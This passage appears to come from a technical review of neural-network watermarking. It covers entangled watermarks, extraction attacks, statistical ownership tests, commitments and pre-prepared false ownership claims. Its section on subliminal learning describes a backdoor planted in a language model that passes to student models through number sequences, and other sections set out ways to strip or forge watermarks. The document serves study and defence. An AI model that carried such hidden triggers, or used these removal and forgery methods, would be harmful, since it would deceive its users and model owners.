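Hu and colleagues argue from the CIFAR-10 results that watermarks with out-of-distribution triggers are extremely fragile. The other datasets don't support such a strong claim, since up to 65% of the distilled copies passed. If the ordinary answers carried no trace of the watermark, the missing-data explanation would also lead us to expect fewer copies to pass.

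Part of the difference may be that a copy needs fewer matches to pass when the task has more classes. With 100 randomly labelled images, fewer than 5% of unmarked models would pass if the test required 16 matches in a ten-class task or four in a hundred-class task. A CIFAR-100 copy could therefore pass after losing 96% of the watermark. On Caltech-101, Hu and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. If the thief's copy started from the same weights, that could also have helped the watermark carry over.

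For years, designers rarely tested these watermarks against extraction. Of the 11 trigger-set methods that Lee and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Jia and colleagues had been tested against it in its original evaluation. Lee and colleagues tested all 11 against six known types of attack, and each method failed against at least two. Their simulated attacker had the model's weights and half of the test images, so many of these failures don't depend on extraction.

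## Tying the watermark to the task: the method of Jia et al.

An extracted copy learns only from the marked model's answers to ordinary inputs, so it can pick up the watermark only if those answers carry some trace of it. Jia and colleagues designed Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE) to leave such a trace. With an ordinary watermark, a network can learn to label a stamped 3 as "5" just by detecting the stamp, without using any of the features it uses to recognise real 5s. EWE also trains the network to represent stamped 3s and real 5s alike, or "entangles" them, so that it recognises both by the same features. A thief's copy has to recognise real 5s too, and if it learns similar features for them, it should also answer "5" to many of the stamped 3s.

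### Measuring how mixed two groups are

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of activations, which can be treated as a point in space. Jia and colleagues measure how thoroughly two groups of points mix with the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL), which they took from earlier work. For N points xᵢ with group labels yᵢ, it is

SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln [ Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) over j in the same group as i / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) over all k ],

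where both inner sums leave out the point i itself. Each exponential scores how close two points are, from 1 if they coincide to almost 0 if they are far apart. The fraction is the share of a point's total closeness that comes from its own group. The temperature T sets the scale, and a small T gives more weight to short distances.

For example, with T = 1, a batch consists of four points on a line. Two stamped images lie at 0 and 1, and two real images of the target class lie at 3 and 4. The stamped image at 1 has a closeness of e⁻¹ = 0.368 to the other stamped image, 0.018 to the real image at 3, and 0.0001 to the one at 4. Its own group accounts for 95% of the total, so its loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. For the image at 0, the share is above 99.9% and the loss is close to 0. By symmetry, the two real images have the same losses as the two stamped ones, so the average loss is about 0.025.

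If the groups alternate instead, with the stamped images at 0 and 2 and the real ones at 1 and 3, the stamped image at 2 has a closeness of only 0.018 to its partner but 0.368 to each real image. Its partner supplies 2.4% of the total, so its loss is 3.72. The average loss over all four points is 3.38, so mixing the groups raises the loss.

The loss can keep rising after the groups have become indistinguishable. If all four points coincided, each would have one neighbour from its own group and two from the other, and the loss would be ln 3, or 1.10. The alternating points score higher because their nearest neighbours belong to the other group. The loss has no upper limit, so the owner has to restrain it during training.

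### The training procedure

The owner chooses a source class for the secret images and a target class for their label. To place the trigger, he calculates how strongly each pixel of the source images affects the SNNL between those images and real images of the target class. He then slides a window the size of the trigger across the resulting map and stamps the trigger where the effect is largest. He can also adjust the pixels in the alternating steps described earlier, which make an unmarked model less likely to give the target label and make entanglement easier.

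Training then alternates between two kinds of batch. After every r batches of ordinary data, the network gets one mixed batch containing secret images and real images of the target class, all with the target label. On the mixed batch, training minimizes

L = cross-entropy − κ · Σₗ SNNL(secret and target images at layer l, Tₗ).

The two groups in the SNNL are the secret images and the real ones. The sum runs over the network's layers, each with its own temperature, which training also adjusts. The SNNL is subtracted because training lowers L, while the owner wants the SNNL to rise. With a plus sign, training would push the secret images into a cluster of their own. The weight κ sets the importance of entanglement relative to correct labels, and is zero on ordinary batches.

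Lowering r or raising κ strengthens the watermark but makes the model less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark when r was above 3, and task accuracy fell sharply when r was below 1. At least a quarter of the batches therefore had to be mixed, whereas Adi and colleagues needed only two secret images for every hundred ordinary ones. With κ around 10, accuracy stayed close to an unmarked model's and the watermark success rate was about 40%. Much larger values of κ brought the success rate close to 100% but made the model considerably less accurate.

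EWE changed the activations as intended. In a digit network with an ordinary watermark, the stamped images and the real 7s formed separate clusters, but with EWE the clusters overlapped. The stamped images also activated more of the same neurons as ordinary digits, and the two sets of activations became more similar, by a standard measure, as κ increased.

### How much of the watermark reached the copies

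Jia and colleagues extracted these models the same way as those with ordinary watermarks. The table shows success rates minus the false watermark rate, and the accuracy lost compared with a model that has an ordinary watermark.

| Task | Accuracy lost | Watermark success on marked model | Watermark success on copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 0.12 points | 99.90% | 65.68% (±10.89) |
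| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.17 points | 87.83% | 58.10% (±12.95) |
| Spoken words | 0.61 points | 96.49% | 41.65% (±22.39) |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 3.31 points | 94.24% | 24.63% (±17.99) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 points | 67.87% | 21.55% (±9.76) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 points | 25.74% | 18.74% (±12.30) |

The copies average 38.39%, compared with 5.77% for copies of models with ordinary watermarks. Accuracy falls by 0.81 points on average. The paper's text gives a range of 18% to 60% for the copies, but its results for MNIST are higher. Jia and colleagues calculate that even the lowest rate would let an owner claim a copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries.

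The MNIST and clothing results are clear because the gap between the two kinds of watermark is several times the variation between runs. The CIFAR-10 result is much less convincing. The marked model gave the target label for only about a quarter of the secret images, so its copies had little of the watermark to learn. The copies' rate of 18.74% is higher than the 7.83% for ordinary watermarks, but both figures varied by more than 12 points between runs.

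### Where the copies got the watermark

The copies in this experiment started from random weights and never trained on a stamped image, so the watermark must have come through the marked model's answers to ordinary inputs. Jia and colleagues give the same explanation for why their watermark resists further training on labels from the marked model. They say these labels contain information about the watermark even when the inputs are legitimate.

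The experiment with rotated images by Hu and colleagues supports this explanation. Models trained to give all these images one fixed wrong label lost so much accuracy that many of their ordinary answers must have changed. Copies trained on those answers still gave the owner's label for 46.53% of the secret images. Random labels changed far fewer ordinary answers, and the copies reproduced only 13.07% of those labels. Fine-tuning the fixed-label models on clean data, whose labels did not come from a marked model, reduced their rate to 10.13%, about the same as an unmarked model's 9.20%.

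*Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (Li, Maharana and Guo, 2024) describes how one feature could carry a watermark into a copy. Suppose an owner takes a picture of a horse with the colour of a typical dog and labels it "dog". The simplest way for the network to learn this label is to rely more on colour when recognising dogs. The thief's queries include pictures of ordinary dogs of that colour, which the marked model confidently labels "dog". The copy learns from these answers that the colour indicates a dog, and may then label the owner's horse "dog" without having seen it. But the copy could also learn to recognise the same dogs by their shape, and then the watermark would be lost. Entanglement makes the copy more likely to learn the right feature but doesn't guarantee this, which fits the wide range of results for EWE.

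The trace should be stronger if the thief records probabilities instead of single labels. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained small networks to memorise points with random labels from three classes. They then trained students on the teacher's answers to 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students that got only the class labels were right about 30% of the time, close to guessing, while those that got the teacher's probabilities were right about 50% of the time. In other settings, students recovered all the memorised labels they had not seen. Because the labels were random, the students could only have learned the unseen ones from the teacher's probabilities.

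The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. If a teacher computes its score from 1,600 weights, its exact scores for 1,600 independent inputs give the thief 1,600 equations, enough to calculate every weight. His copy then has everything the teacher memorised. This works only if the queries vary in every direction. Ordinary digits can't reveal the weight on a corner pixel that is always dark, because each equation multiplies that weight by zero. Behrens and Zdeborová's held-out points came from the same distribution as the student's training points. An ordinary watermark depends on a direction that the thief's queries never cover, and entanglement moves the watermark towards the directions that they do cover.

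The watermark may also be less likely to carry over to a copy with a different architecture. Jia and colleagues assumed that the thief knows the marked model's architecture. In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) extracted a model with an entangled watermark into a copy with a different architecture, and the watermark's success rate was only 3.37%. They were promoting a competing method, so the test is not neutral. But the result is plausible, because a different kind of network may learn to recognise the same ordinary images by different features.

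### Hidden transfer between models that start alike

Research on "subliminal learning" since 2025 has shown that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a language model prompted to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences. A second model trained on these numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

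Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning in digit classifiers. They gave a network three extra outputs that stood for no class, and trained the teacher to classify MNIST digits using only its ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned to imitate only the three extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student still classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly.

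The shared starting weights explain how this is possible. Suppose training the teacher changed these weights by a small amount Δ. To a first approximation, any output changes by JΔ, where J describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce its squared error on that output, its weights change by

δ = η · JᵀJΔ, and so δ · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whichever output the student imitates. This calculation covers only a single step. Kitkana and Arora found that, over a full training run, 78% of the student's steps also reduced its error on digits. The steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that reduces this error, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small overlap from every step, the student imitated the extra outputs just as well,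 but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, about what guessing would give.

This mechanism can't explain Jia and colleagues' results, because their copies had new random weights. But it matters when a thief starts from the same public model as the owner did, which is common with language models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested this with a backdoor in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They trained a language model, the teacher, to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, and had it write number sequences without any names or French. They then trained students from the same base model on these sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names or no names. The teachers' rate for female names was 95.5%.

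The students had learned both the trigger and the French, since the backdoor also worked for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on. But the effect was fragile. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher. A student trained on the numbers without the probabilities needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. In a separate test of letter counting, a student from a different base model learned nothing measurable from the teacher's answers.

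*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found, by contrast, that number sequences passed on the teacher's knowledge of a benchmark but not a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests. Its explanation is that broad knowledge changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a rarely triggered rule leaves them unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. Dubiński and colleagues' student models show that such a rule can change the probabilities even without the trigger, at least for models with the same starting weights. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns to add a fixed vector to its activations, but finds that a similar account fails for the digit classifiers.

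An owner can't rely on any of this to support an ownership claim, because he doesn't control the thief's starting weights. But it does mean an extracted copy of a model with an ordinary watermark may occasionally keep more of the watermark than the missing-data explanation predicts.

### Attacks on an entangled watermark

Jia and colleagues also attacked their own watermark. Most of the attacks were on extracted copies, where the watermark is already weaker. Several hardly helped the thief:

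- Pruning the neurons that ordinary inputs activate least often reduced the success rate below 20% only after the copy had lost more than 40 points of accuracy.
- Fine-pruning worked better, but a success rate of about 20% remained after the thief had removed half of the neurons.
- A copy of a German traffic-sign model kept its watermark when the thief retrained its last layers on American signs. Retraining every layer with large steps weakened the watermark, but destroyed the copy's earlier knowledge first.
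- A thief who added a second entangled watermark couldn't make it last. Fine-pruning on the original model's answers removed the thief's watermark and left the owner's in place.

The fine-pruning results depend on where the labels came from. The thief retrained the pruned copy on the marked model's answers, which taught it the watermark again. Correct labels from another source might remove much more of the watermark. Jia and colleagues reply that a thief with enough such labels could train his own model and would have no reason to steal one. That is true if he has a full training set, but a small set of correct labels might be enough to remove the watermark from a stolen copy without being enough to train a good model.

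Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the watermark. This backdoor detector looks for a class that the model assigns to images from all the other classes after unusually small changes, and it treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. On Fashion-MNIST, models with an ordinary watermark scored 8.84 on average and models with an entangled one scored 1.24. One reason is that EWE marks a single source class, while the detector is designed to find triggers that work on every class. A low score doesn't mean that the model is safe to use, because Zhu and colleagues' 200-pixel attack made a model with this watermark misclassify most images.

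A thief who knows the method can also try to reverse it by training the copy to keep stamped images and real images of the target class apart. Jia and colleagues gave this thief everything except the source and target classes, which he had to guess. On MNIST, the watermark's success rate fell from 41.62% to 30.14% after a wrong guess and to 0.08% after a correct one. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 48.81% to 22.82% after a wrong guess and to 6.34% after a correct one. They argue that trying all 90 pairs of classes would take too much work. But a thief who has the trigger doesn't need to guess, because he can stamp a few images from each class, send them to the marked model and see which ones it misclassifies. The number of class pairs therefore adds very little to the protection that comes from keeping the trigger secret.

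Jia and colleagues accept that their method fails completely if the thief knows both the trigger and the settings. The thief could then refuse to answer stamped inputs, train the copy to label them correctly, or separate them from the target class during extraction. They compare the settings to a cryptographic key, which the owner must keep secret even if everyone knows the method.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The mixed batches require the owner to train on 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Entanglement is also difficult in ResNets because each block of layers adds its input to its output, so any visible difference between a stamped image and a real image of the target class can pass straight through. Forcing the network to represent the two images similarly makes it confuse the source and target classes. Jia and colleagues therefore watermarked their ResNets with out-of-distribution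 images, whose entanglement harms accuracy less. The watermark also became weaker as the number of classes grew, possibly because it is harder to bring two chosen clusters together among many others.

### Later designs

Later methods also tie the watermark to ordinary features, but choose different secret inputs. Li, Maharana and Guo's method, MAT, uses unaltered training images that already have features of two classes. The owner trains a model, finds the images whose second-best class scores closest to the correct one, and relabels them with that second-best class. Suppose that, in a simple two-class model, such an image has a horse feature of strength 0.8 and a dog feature of strength 0.2. If the model weighs both features equally, it gives "dog" a probability of only 35%, so training still has to change the answer. MAT therefore adds a penalty for the distance between the image's features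 and the average features of real dogs.

Li and colleagues report that MAT survives extraction better than earlier methods, even when the thief queries the model with a different dataset. However, MAT labels an ambiguous image with its second-best class, which is the mistake an honestly trained model is most likely to make. Such a model could therefore match the watermark, so an owner who uses MAT would need to measure the false watermark rate carefully on unmarked models.

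Lv and colleagues' MEA-Defender builds each secret image from parts of two ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10, they pasted pictures of aeroplanes and cars together in a particular way and labelled the results "bird". The thief's queries include plenty of aeroplanes and cars, but not these combinations. One part of the loss trains the model to answer "bird", while another keeps its probabilities for the combined image close to those for ordinary aeroplanes and cars. An answer of 40% bird, 30% aeroplane and 30% car would be a compromise between the two. The owner also trains the model to give an ordinary label to images that combine the same classes in other ways, which makes the secret harder to find by accident.

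In Lv and colleagues' experiments, which covered seven combinations of dataset and training method with up to three extraction attacks on each, the copies gave the secret label for between 59.20% and 97.93% of the secret inputs. When the copy of a CIFAR-10 model had a different architecture from the original, the average was 64.04%. A thief who queried the CIFAR-10 model with unrelated photographs got a copy that was only 22.51% accurate but still gave the secret label for 65.44% of the secret images. A model that poor may give the secret label often because it overuses some classes, so the fair comparison would be with equally poor unmarked models.

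*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) trains the model to treat a whole set of secret inputs as an extra class with its own features. It uses this set instead of individual mislabelled images, on the grounds that a thief can remove those by disturbing the model's decision boundaries. The owner then checks whether a suspect model's outputs for the secret inputs cluster together, rather than averaging single predictions.

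### Retests by a competitor

Hu and colleagues tested several of these methods together. Their figures come from the ownership test described earlier, which at most one in 20 unmarked models would pass. They give the share of marked models that passed, which is different from the success rates above. On CIFAR-10, where an unmarked model had an accuracy of 94.6%, they found the following:

| Method | Accuracy lost | Detected after fine-tuning | Detected after distillation | Detected after adversarial pruning |
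| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entangled watermark | 3.1 points | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| MEA-Defender | 17.7 points | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Class-feature watermark | 0.9 points | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| TOPMark, Hu and colleagues' own method | 0.0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Distillation is the attack closest to extraction, and the entangled watermark survived it far more often than the older abstract images (20%) or stamped logos (10%). This independent result is good support for Jia and colleagues' central claim. But the watermark lowered accuracy by much more than 0.81 points, partly because Hu and colleagues compared it with an unmarked model, while Jia and colleagues compared it with one that had an ordinary watermark. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also about nine points less accurate to begin with.

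Results on the other datasets were mixed. The entangled watermark passed every distillation test on CIFAR-100 but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. On Caltech-101 it lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, and Hu and colleagues detected it in only 35% of the distilled copies. MEA-Defender failed all the distillation tests on CIFAR-100, although Hu and colleagues note that their thief had much less data than the thief in Lv and colleagues' tests.

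### How much a single label can carry

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the limit, mentioned earlier, on what a label can carry. Let Y be the correct class of a secret input, Y_w the owner's label for it, and Ŷ the model's answer. If the owner chooses Y_w independently of Y, their Proposition 3 states that

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y),

where C is the number of classes. The left side is the information that the answer gives about the owner's label to someone who already knows the correct class. The proof takes only a few lines. Adding I(Ŷ; Y) to the left side gives the total information that the answer carries about both labels, and one answer out of C can't carry more than log C.

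With ten equally common classes, the total is 3.32 bits. A model that classifies 95% of the secret inputs correctly, with its errors spread evenly, uses 2.88 bits for the correct class. That leaves at most 0.44 bits per input for the watermark, and none if the model makes no errors.

The limit matters less if the model can misclassify the secret inputs, but the owner must then stop these errors from spreading to ordinary images. A distinctive trigger does this well, but a copy then doesn't learn the watermark. If the secret inputs resemble ordinary images, the watermark is more likely to survive in a copy, but errors on ordinary images are also more likely. The proposition doesn't establish how large the accuracy loss must be. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the class-feature watermark survived distillation on all three datasets and lowered accuracy by between 0.9 and 4.4 points, so a watermark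 can survive without a loss of 17.7 points. That method may be partly exempt from the limit because it checks how outputs cluster instead of counting labels.

TOPMark, Hu and colleagues' own method, puts the watermark in the probabilities of the classes the model does not choose. The owner takes some training images, rotates them, and assigns each a secret bit, 0 or 1. A hash of his identity, the model's identity and a secret key divides the classes into two groups. To read a bit, he ignores the top prediction and compares the average probability in each group. Suppose the model gives a rotated cat a 90% probability of being a cat. If the four remaining classes in group 1 average 2% each and the five in group 0 average 0.4%, the bit is 1. Training adjusts these small probabilities to match the secret bits, while the model still answers "cat".

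TOPMark reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points across six datasets of images, text and tables. Hu and colleagues detected it in at least 95% of models after every attack in their main tests, and they could detect it reliably from only the three highest probabilities. When the thief trained a copy on single labels for CIFAR-100, the detection rate was only 55%, but the copy's accuracy was also low, at 52.5% compared with 75.6% for the original.

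The results need an independent check because Hu and colleagues ran their own method and its competitors themselves, and in the main comparison they read TOPMark from the full list of probabilities. The method also loses some of the advantage of black-box verification by labels alone, because the owner has no probabilities to compare if the operator of a stolen model returns only its top answer.

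## Querying a suspect model and judging the evidence

Unmarked models give the paired output for a few of the secret inputs by chance, so an owner who tests a suspect model must show that it has too many matches to be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that the suspect matches no more often than an unmarked model.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose a task has ten classes, the owner sends 30 secret inputs, and an unmarked model has a one in ten chance of matching each, whatever it does with the others. The probability of exactly k matches is

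(30 choose k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ,

where "30 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k of the 30 queries. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of reaching a given count:

| Matches out of 30 | Chance that an unmarked model gets at least this many |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 58.9% |
| 5 | 17.5% |
| 6 | 7.3% |
| 7 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 14 | 0.00003% |

An unmarked model gets three matches on average. To claim a copy with 95% confidence, the owner needs at least seven matches, the lowest count that unmarked models reach less than 5% of the time.

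Seven matches out of 30 is 23.3%, which is close to the threshold Jia and colleagues get with a T-test, a standard test for comparing averages. They find that 30 queries are enough if the suspect matches more than 23% of the secret inputs. They never use fewer than 30 because they approximate the number of matches by a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small samples. The exact calculation has no such minimum. A direct copy that matches everything would pass after two queries, because an unmarked model has only a 1 in 100 chance of matching both.

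A copy with a match rate of 23.3% produces at least seven matches about 57% of the time, and a copy with a rate of 30% does so about 84% of the time. For the entangled CIFAR-10 copies, which have a match rate of 18.74%, Jia and colleagues calculate that the owner needs just under 100 queries. With 100 queries, the exact test requires at least 16 matches, which such a copy would produce about 80% of the time.

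But the 18.74% is what remains after subtracting the false watermark rate, so Jia and colleagues should not have compared it with a false watermark rate of 10%. If unmarked models matched 10% of the inputs, the copy would match 28.74%, and 30 queries would usually be enough to detect the watermark. Their comparison therefore makes the watermark look harder to detect than it is.

Assuming a false watermark rate of 10% also makes ordinary watermarks look worse. Copies with these watermarks matched 5.77 percentage points more often than unmarked models on average, which seems too small a difference to be useful at that rate. If the true rate were 1%, four matches in 100 queries would be enough evidence, and a copy with a match rate of 6.77% would produce at least four about nine times in ten. But the owner would have to know the rate accurately to rely on it.

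The 2.6% in the table is the chance that an unmarked model passes, not the chance that a model that passes is unmarked. An owner who applies the seven-match rule to 200 unrelated services should expect about five to pass by luck. If the owner required 14 matches, the chance that any of the 200 would pass by luck would be below one in 10,000.

### One stamp and one target class

The calculation assumes the 30 queries are independent. With one stamp and one target class, they aren't, because an unmarked model tends to react to the stamp the same way each time. Suppose one unmarked model in ten treats the stamp as a feature of the target class and nearly always gives the chosen label, while the other nine never do. The false watermark rate still averages 10%, but one unmarked model in ten now passes the test instead of one in 39. More queries don't help, because they only measure the same model's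 response to the stamp more precisely.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many separately trained unmarked models the owner has tested. If 30 unmarked models all fail the test, the owner can be 95% confident only that no more than about 9.5% of unmarked models would pass, because at that rate all 30 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a share above 5% with the same confidence, the owner needs 59 models that all fail. Training that many is affordable for small image classifiers but not for very expensive models.

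Jia and colleagues' upper limit of 1/K for the false watermark rate can be too low. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the entangled watermark to ten ImageNet classes, for which the limit is 10%, and the highest rate among their unmarked models was 12.0%. On CIFAR-10, the highest rate was 1.8%.

Independent random labels avoid most of this trouble.

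### What a match proves about theft

Matching far more pairs than chance would predict doesn't prove that the suspect model's operator stole it. The operator may have a licence, or may have bought the model in good faith from the thief. If the pairs have leaked, the operator may have trained on them without knowing it.

A failed test doesn't clear the suspect either, because an extracted copy can lose the watermark.

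### Fixing the pairs before seeing the model

Someone could falsely claim another person's model by recording its answers to odd inputs and presenting them as secret watermark pairs. A judge should therefore accept only pairs that the claimant fixed before having access to the model.

Adi and colleagues enforce this rule with a cryptographic commitment. For each secret input and each label, the owner draws a random string r and publishes a short code, such as a cryptographic hash of the secret and r together. Nobody can work out the secret from the code (a property called "hiding"), and the owner cannot later find a different secret that fits the same code ("binding"). The random string is necessary because a ten-class task has only ten possible labels, so without it anyone could hash all ten and see which one produced the published code.

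The published codes form the verification key, while the pairs and the random strings form the secret marking key. The owner has to publish the codes on a time-stamped public record, such as a blockchain, before making a claim. He then opens the commitments to a judge, who checks that

- every label in the trigger set is wrong;
- each secret and its random string reproduce the published code;
- the suspect gives the chosen label for all but a small share ε of the pairs.

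Adi and colleagues define two kinds of fraud that the scheme must prevent, each as a game that a cheat should almost never win. In the "non-trivial ownership" game, the cheat prepares his keys before somebody trains a fresh model, and he wins if his keys pass the test on that model. Binding stops him from changing his pairs afterwards, so he has to predict the model's answers. In the "unforgeability" game, the cheat has a marked model and the real owner's published codes, and he wins if he can produce secrets that fit those codes and pass the test. Hiding is meant to make this impossible.

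The judge's last check is much stricter than Jia and colleagues' test. If ε is 5%, a suspect must match at least 95 out of 100 pairs. Adi and colleagues choose the size of the trigger set with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a count of independent random events is to fall far from its average. With ten classes and the same ε, 62 pairs are enough to push the chance of an accidental pass below 2⁻¹²⁸. But an extracted copy that matches 20% or even 60% of the pairs would also fail. To catch such copies, a judge has to accept far fewer matches, which makes cheating easier.

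Opening the commitments also reveals the secret pairs, and anyone who learns them can train a stolen model to give different outputs for those inputs. Adi and colleagues accept this risk when a trusted judge keeps the pairs confidential. For public proofs, an owner could train the model on several trigger sets and reveal one at a time, but a model can learn only a limited number before it loses accuracy.

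Adi and colleagues also sketch a method that allows any number of public proofs. It uses a zero-knowledge argument, which lets the owner convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Every label must be wrong, which is difficult to prove this way because a person has to look at the image to confirm it. The owner therefore commits to extra pairs and lets the checker open about half of them at random. If a cheat had included 20 correct labels, the chance that the checker would open none of them is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The unopened pairs stay secret and are used for the proof. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of that proof as an open problem.

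### False claims prepared in advance

Liu and colleagues accept that time-stamped commitments defeat a cheat who invents his pairs after seeing a model, but they show how a cheat can prepare pairs that will match models nobody has trained yet.

A false claimant trains a model for a common task, along with a few others on similar data. He then takes 100 ordinary images and alters each one slightly to raise the error of all his models at once. He records the wrong answers as the labels, commits to the pairs, and waits. Because such adversarial examples often fool other models too, a stranger's honestly trained model is likely to make the same mistakes. The labels are wrong, the commitments are valid and the time stamp is early, so the claim passes every check.

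Adi and colleagues' security proof doesn't rule out this attack, because it assumes that an honest model makes no more errors on the cheat's images than on ordinary ones. The cheat selects and alters his images to break that assumption.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack with a cheat and a suspect who used different architectures and training data. They compared the suspect's match rate with two possible thresholds, the highest rate among unmarked models and the lowest rate among copies made by fine-tuning the marked model on its own answers.

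| Task | Method | Highest rate, unmarked models | Lowest rate, fine-tuned copies | Honest suspect's rate on false pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Adi and colleagues | 10.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Entangled watermark | 1.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Adi and colleagues | 15.0% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Entangled watermark | 12.0% | 63.0% | 87.6% |
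| Facial attributes | Adi and colleagues | 25.7% | 59.0% | 68.4% |
| Facial attributes | Entangled watermark | 3.7% | 2.0% | 68.0% |

The suspect in the last two rows was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. Liu and colleagues knew neither its architecture nor its training data. This task has only two labels, so a match rate of 68% is less striking than it would be with ten labels. In the last row, the threshold is of little use because the fine-tuned copies matched less often than the unmarked models did.

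The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, altering the images took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes for each of the ten extra models. The cheat's own model could also be much worse than the suspect's.

Raising the threshold is a poor solution because real copies may match less often than honest models do under a false claim. The honest CIFAR-10 model matched 69.3% of the false entangled pairs. Jia and colleagues' extracted CIFAR-10 copies, which started from new weights, matched only 18.74 percentage points more than unmarked models. Any threshold high enough to reject the false claim would also miss those copies.

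The attack also works on DAWN, a scheme that avoids the missing-training problem. With DAWN, the service deliberately returns wrong labels, determined by a secret key, for a small fraction of its customers' queries. A thief who extracts the model trains his copy on these wrong labels, and the queries and their wrong labels become the watermark pairs. But the owner also has to show that the inputs came from a customer, and Liu and colleagues point out that a cheat can simply claim they did.

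The most practical defence that Liu and colleagues consider is for the judge to train several independent models and run the claimant's pairs on them. If those models also match the pairs, the judge rejects the claim. This measures the false watermark rate for the actual pairs, so the judge doesn't have to rely on the claimant's figure. A determined cheat could extract the judge's models and design pairs that those models don't match, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The judge could also choose the trigger set, but then owners would have to involve the judge before releasing each model.

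Developers can protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the match rate on the false pairs from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. That match rate is still more than three times the chance rate, so a developer would still be at risk from a judge who applied the seven-out-of-30 rule.

Fingerprints found in a finished model have the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates false ownership claims against three such fingerprinting methods, using only a simple one-step technique for creating adversarial examples. It proposes "targeted" fingerprints as a defence.

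### Pairs derived from a key or a signature

A cheat can prepare false pairs because he is free to shape the inputs. *ChainMarks* removes most of this freedom. The owner picks a secret key K and applies a one-way function F, such as a cryptographic hash, again and again:

B_L = F(K), and Bᵢ₋₁ = F(Bᵢ).

Each result B is used as a secret image, which looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit for each image. With ten classes, the digits are decimal, so a 256-bit signature supplies 78 labels. If a cheater alters an image to get the answer he wants, the altered image no longer fits the chain. He also can't include the chain in a gradient-based search for suitable images, because a hash has no gradient.

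The chain also lets an owner reveal some pairs without exposing the rest. If the owner shows a judge the images B₁ to B₂₀, nobody can calculate B₂₁ from B₂₀.

However, the statistical threshold in *ChainMarks* is unsafe. For ten classes, it requires only 14 matches out of 100, and *ChainMarks* gives the chance of an accidental pass as about 2 × 10⁻¹². The calculation assumes that the number of matches averages ten and hardly varies, because the tested network gave almost all noise images the same label. But such a network gets a match each time that label appears in the signature, and in about 12% of random signatures it appears 14 or more times. A judge should therefore count how often the most common label appears in the signature and require clearly more matches than that. If the signature is just a hash of the owner's name, which *ChainMarks* allows, a cheat could also try several spellings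 of the name, so the time stamp is still necessary.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) connects a separate circuit in parallel with the network instead of training the watermark into it. The circuit checks whether an input carries a message with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the network's answer with a wrong label chosen by the owner. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

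The watermark doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, and fine-tuning the network can't weaken it. Someone who can only query the model can't detect the circuit or forge an input that activates it, but a thief who has the model file may be able to find the circuit and delete it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark doesn't protect against extraction, because a copy trained on the model's answers doesn't contain the circuit. They suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate.

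### When both sides have a working watermark

A thief can add his own watermark to a stolen model, so that both his pairs and the owner's pass the test. If both sides committed to their pairs, the owner's commitment should be older, so Liu and colleagues settle such disputes in favor of the older commitment. This rule fails against pairs prepared in advance, because a cheat may have committed to them years before the owner trained the model.

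A judge can also compare the two parties' models. The owner's original should contain only the owner's watermark, while the thief's version contains both. This works only if the owner kept the original and the thief trained his pairs into the copy. If he instead found inputs that already give the answers he wants, they may work on the original too.

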